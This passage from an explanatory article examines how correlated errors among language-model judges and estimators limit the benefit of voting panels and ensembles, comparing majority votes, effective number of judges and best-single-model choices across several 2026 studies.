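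Among open-weight models from different families, the average score correlation was 0.58 on good cases and 0.60 on bad ones. For individual pairs, the gap between good and bad cases could be much larger. After adjusting for capability and task, Li and Hai found no detectable difference between pairs from the same family and pairs from different families.

When judges' errors overlap more on bad cases than on good ones, unanimous approval can be evidence that a case is bad. Suppose nine judges each approve 75% of good cases, independently, and 25% of bad cases overall. Suppose also that 10% of bad cases contain a trap that fools all nine, and that the judges err independently on the rest. All nine then approve 7.5% of good cases and 10% of bad ones, so a unanimous vote favors the conclusion that the case is bad. Exactly eight approvals are overwhelming evidence that it is good, because the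 trap never produces a split vote.

Li and Hai used half of the items to choose how many approvals a committee should require and the other half to test that choice. Their loss was the share of good cases rejected plus the share of bad cases accepted, with the second share multiplied by a weight from 0.25 to 4. A simple majority had an average loss of 60.25 (losses are multiplied by 100 here). Choosing the threshold to suit the weight, while assuming independent errors, reduced the loss to 52.50, and including the measured correlations reduced it to 50.77. More than four fifths of the improvement therefore came from considering the relative weight of the two mistakes, but including the correlations still changed the chosen threshold in 41% of cases.

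The models gave one-word verdicts in the main test. When Li and Hai let some of them reason first, the estimated correlation on bad cases fell for the open-weight models in all four tasks, though the evidence was weak for maths. They detected no change for the other eight models on the two tasks they could compare. Kohli found that reasoning increased overlap, so its effect seems to depend on the models or the task.

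### Independence without accuracy

A panel can have a high effective number and still be inaccurate. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, compared several panels on the same 400 pairs of replies from RewardBench. In the panel of ten, the five small models (Phi-3.5-mini, Mistral-7B-v0.3, Gemma-2-9B, Qwen-2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B) each voted twice, with a different prompt each time.

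| Panel | Judges | Error correlation | Effective number | Majority right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small open-weight models | 10 | 0.18 | 3.75 | 60.3% |
| GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5, Grok 4.5 | 3 | 0.56 | 1.41 | 93.3% |
| Six leading models, five small ones | 11 | 0.19 | 3.83 | 91.5% |

The panel of ten loses some accuracy because the researchers count its frequent ties as wrong. Even so, the panel with the lowest effective number was the most accurate. The effective number measures how much averaging reduces the variance of the members' errors, not how large those errors were before averaging. Large differences in accuracy also limit the correlation between leading and small models, which makes the mixed panel look more independent.

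The mixed panel did better on a second data set, about the safety of replies, where its majority was right 71.3% of the time, compared with 68.0% for the panel of three. All six models averaged 68% accuracy there, and the leading ones were not as far ahead, so the smaller ones had more to contribute.

Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026) found a similar result for numerical estimates in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*. They asked 15 open-weight models with 3 to 72 billion parameters, including gpt-oss-20b and Llama 3.3 70B, for rough estimates of quantities that are hard to look up. Averaging the logarithms of thirty answers from the same model reduced its error by a median of only 1.7%. About 91% of the variance in the errors came from mistakes that a model repeated every time it answered the same question. Letting copies of a model debate reduced their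 disagreement by 93% but hardly improved their estimates, much as social influence did in Lorenz and colleagues' experiment.

Mixing different models helped more. A team of five similarly accurate models had an error 6.6% lower than the average for teams that each used only one of those models. But none of the 4,928 mixtures that Fortuna and Bertalanič tried was significantly better than a team made only of the most accurate model, gpt-oss-20b. Across mixtures of five models, the team's error had a correlation of 0.98 with its members' average individual error and almost no relation to how correlated their errors were.

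This differs from Douven's result because the two studies set weights differently. Fortuna and Bertalanič averaged the answers in each team equally, so a poor model always added its full share of error. Douven's regression could give such a model a small or negative weight.

### When to use the best single model

The best model alone beats the equal average if its error variance is lower. By the variance formula, its variance must be at least 54% below the group's average variance when nine models have an error correlation of 0.39. When three models have a correlation of 0.77, it only has to be 15% below.

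The second figure is realistic for forecasting. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of GPT-4o, a Claude model and a Gemini model on 568 questions. The paper contrasts these with correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters, but the comparison depends on the questions. For example, the errors of the economists in Siqueira Neto and Fontanari's data had a correlation of roughly 0.8.

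The best single model also tends to beat a majority vote when the models differ widely in accuracy. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026), 15 models answered 305 multiple-choice questions with four options each. Gemini 3.1 Pro was right on 90.5%, the weakest model on 57.7%, and the majority vote on 84.3%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but this is weak evidence that better weights could achieve far more, because at least one of 15 independent random guessers would be right 98.7% of the time.

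In Bugaud's TextVQA results, by contrast, five models had accuracies between 80% and 83%, and their errors overlapped less than on the other two data sets. The flat vote beat the best model by three percentage points.

When models are about equally accurate and their errors overlap heavily, choosing between the best model, the mean and the median makes little difference. In *ForecastGym* (2026), the best of four models had a Brier score of 0.217, their mean 0.219 and their median 0.215. A prediction market scored 0.176 alone and 0.179 when blended with the models at a fifth of the weight, so leaving the models out gave the better score.
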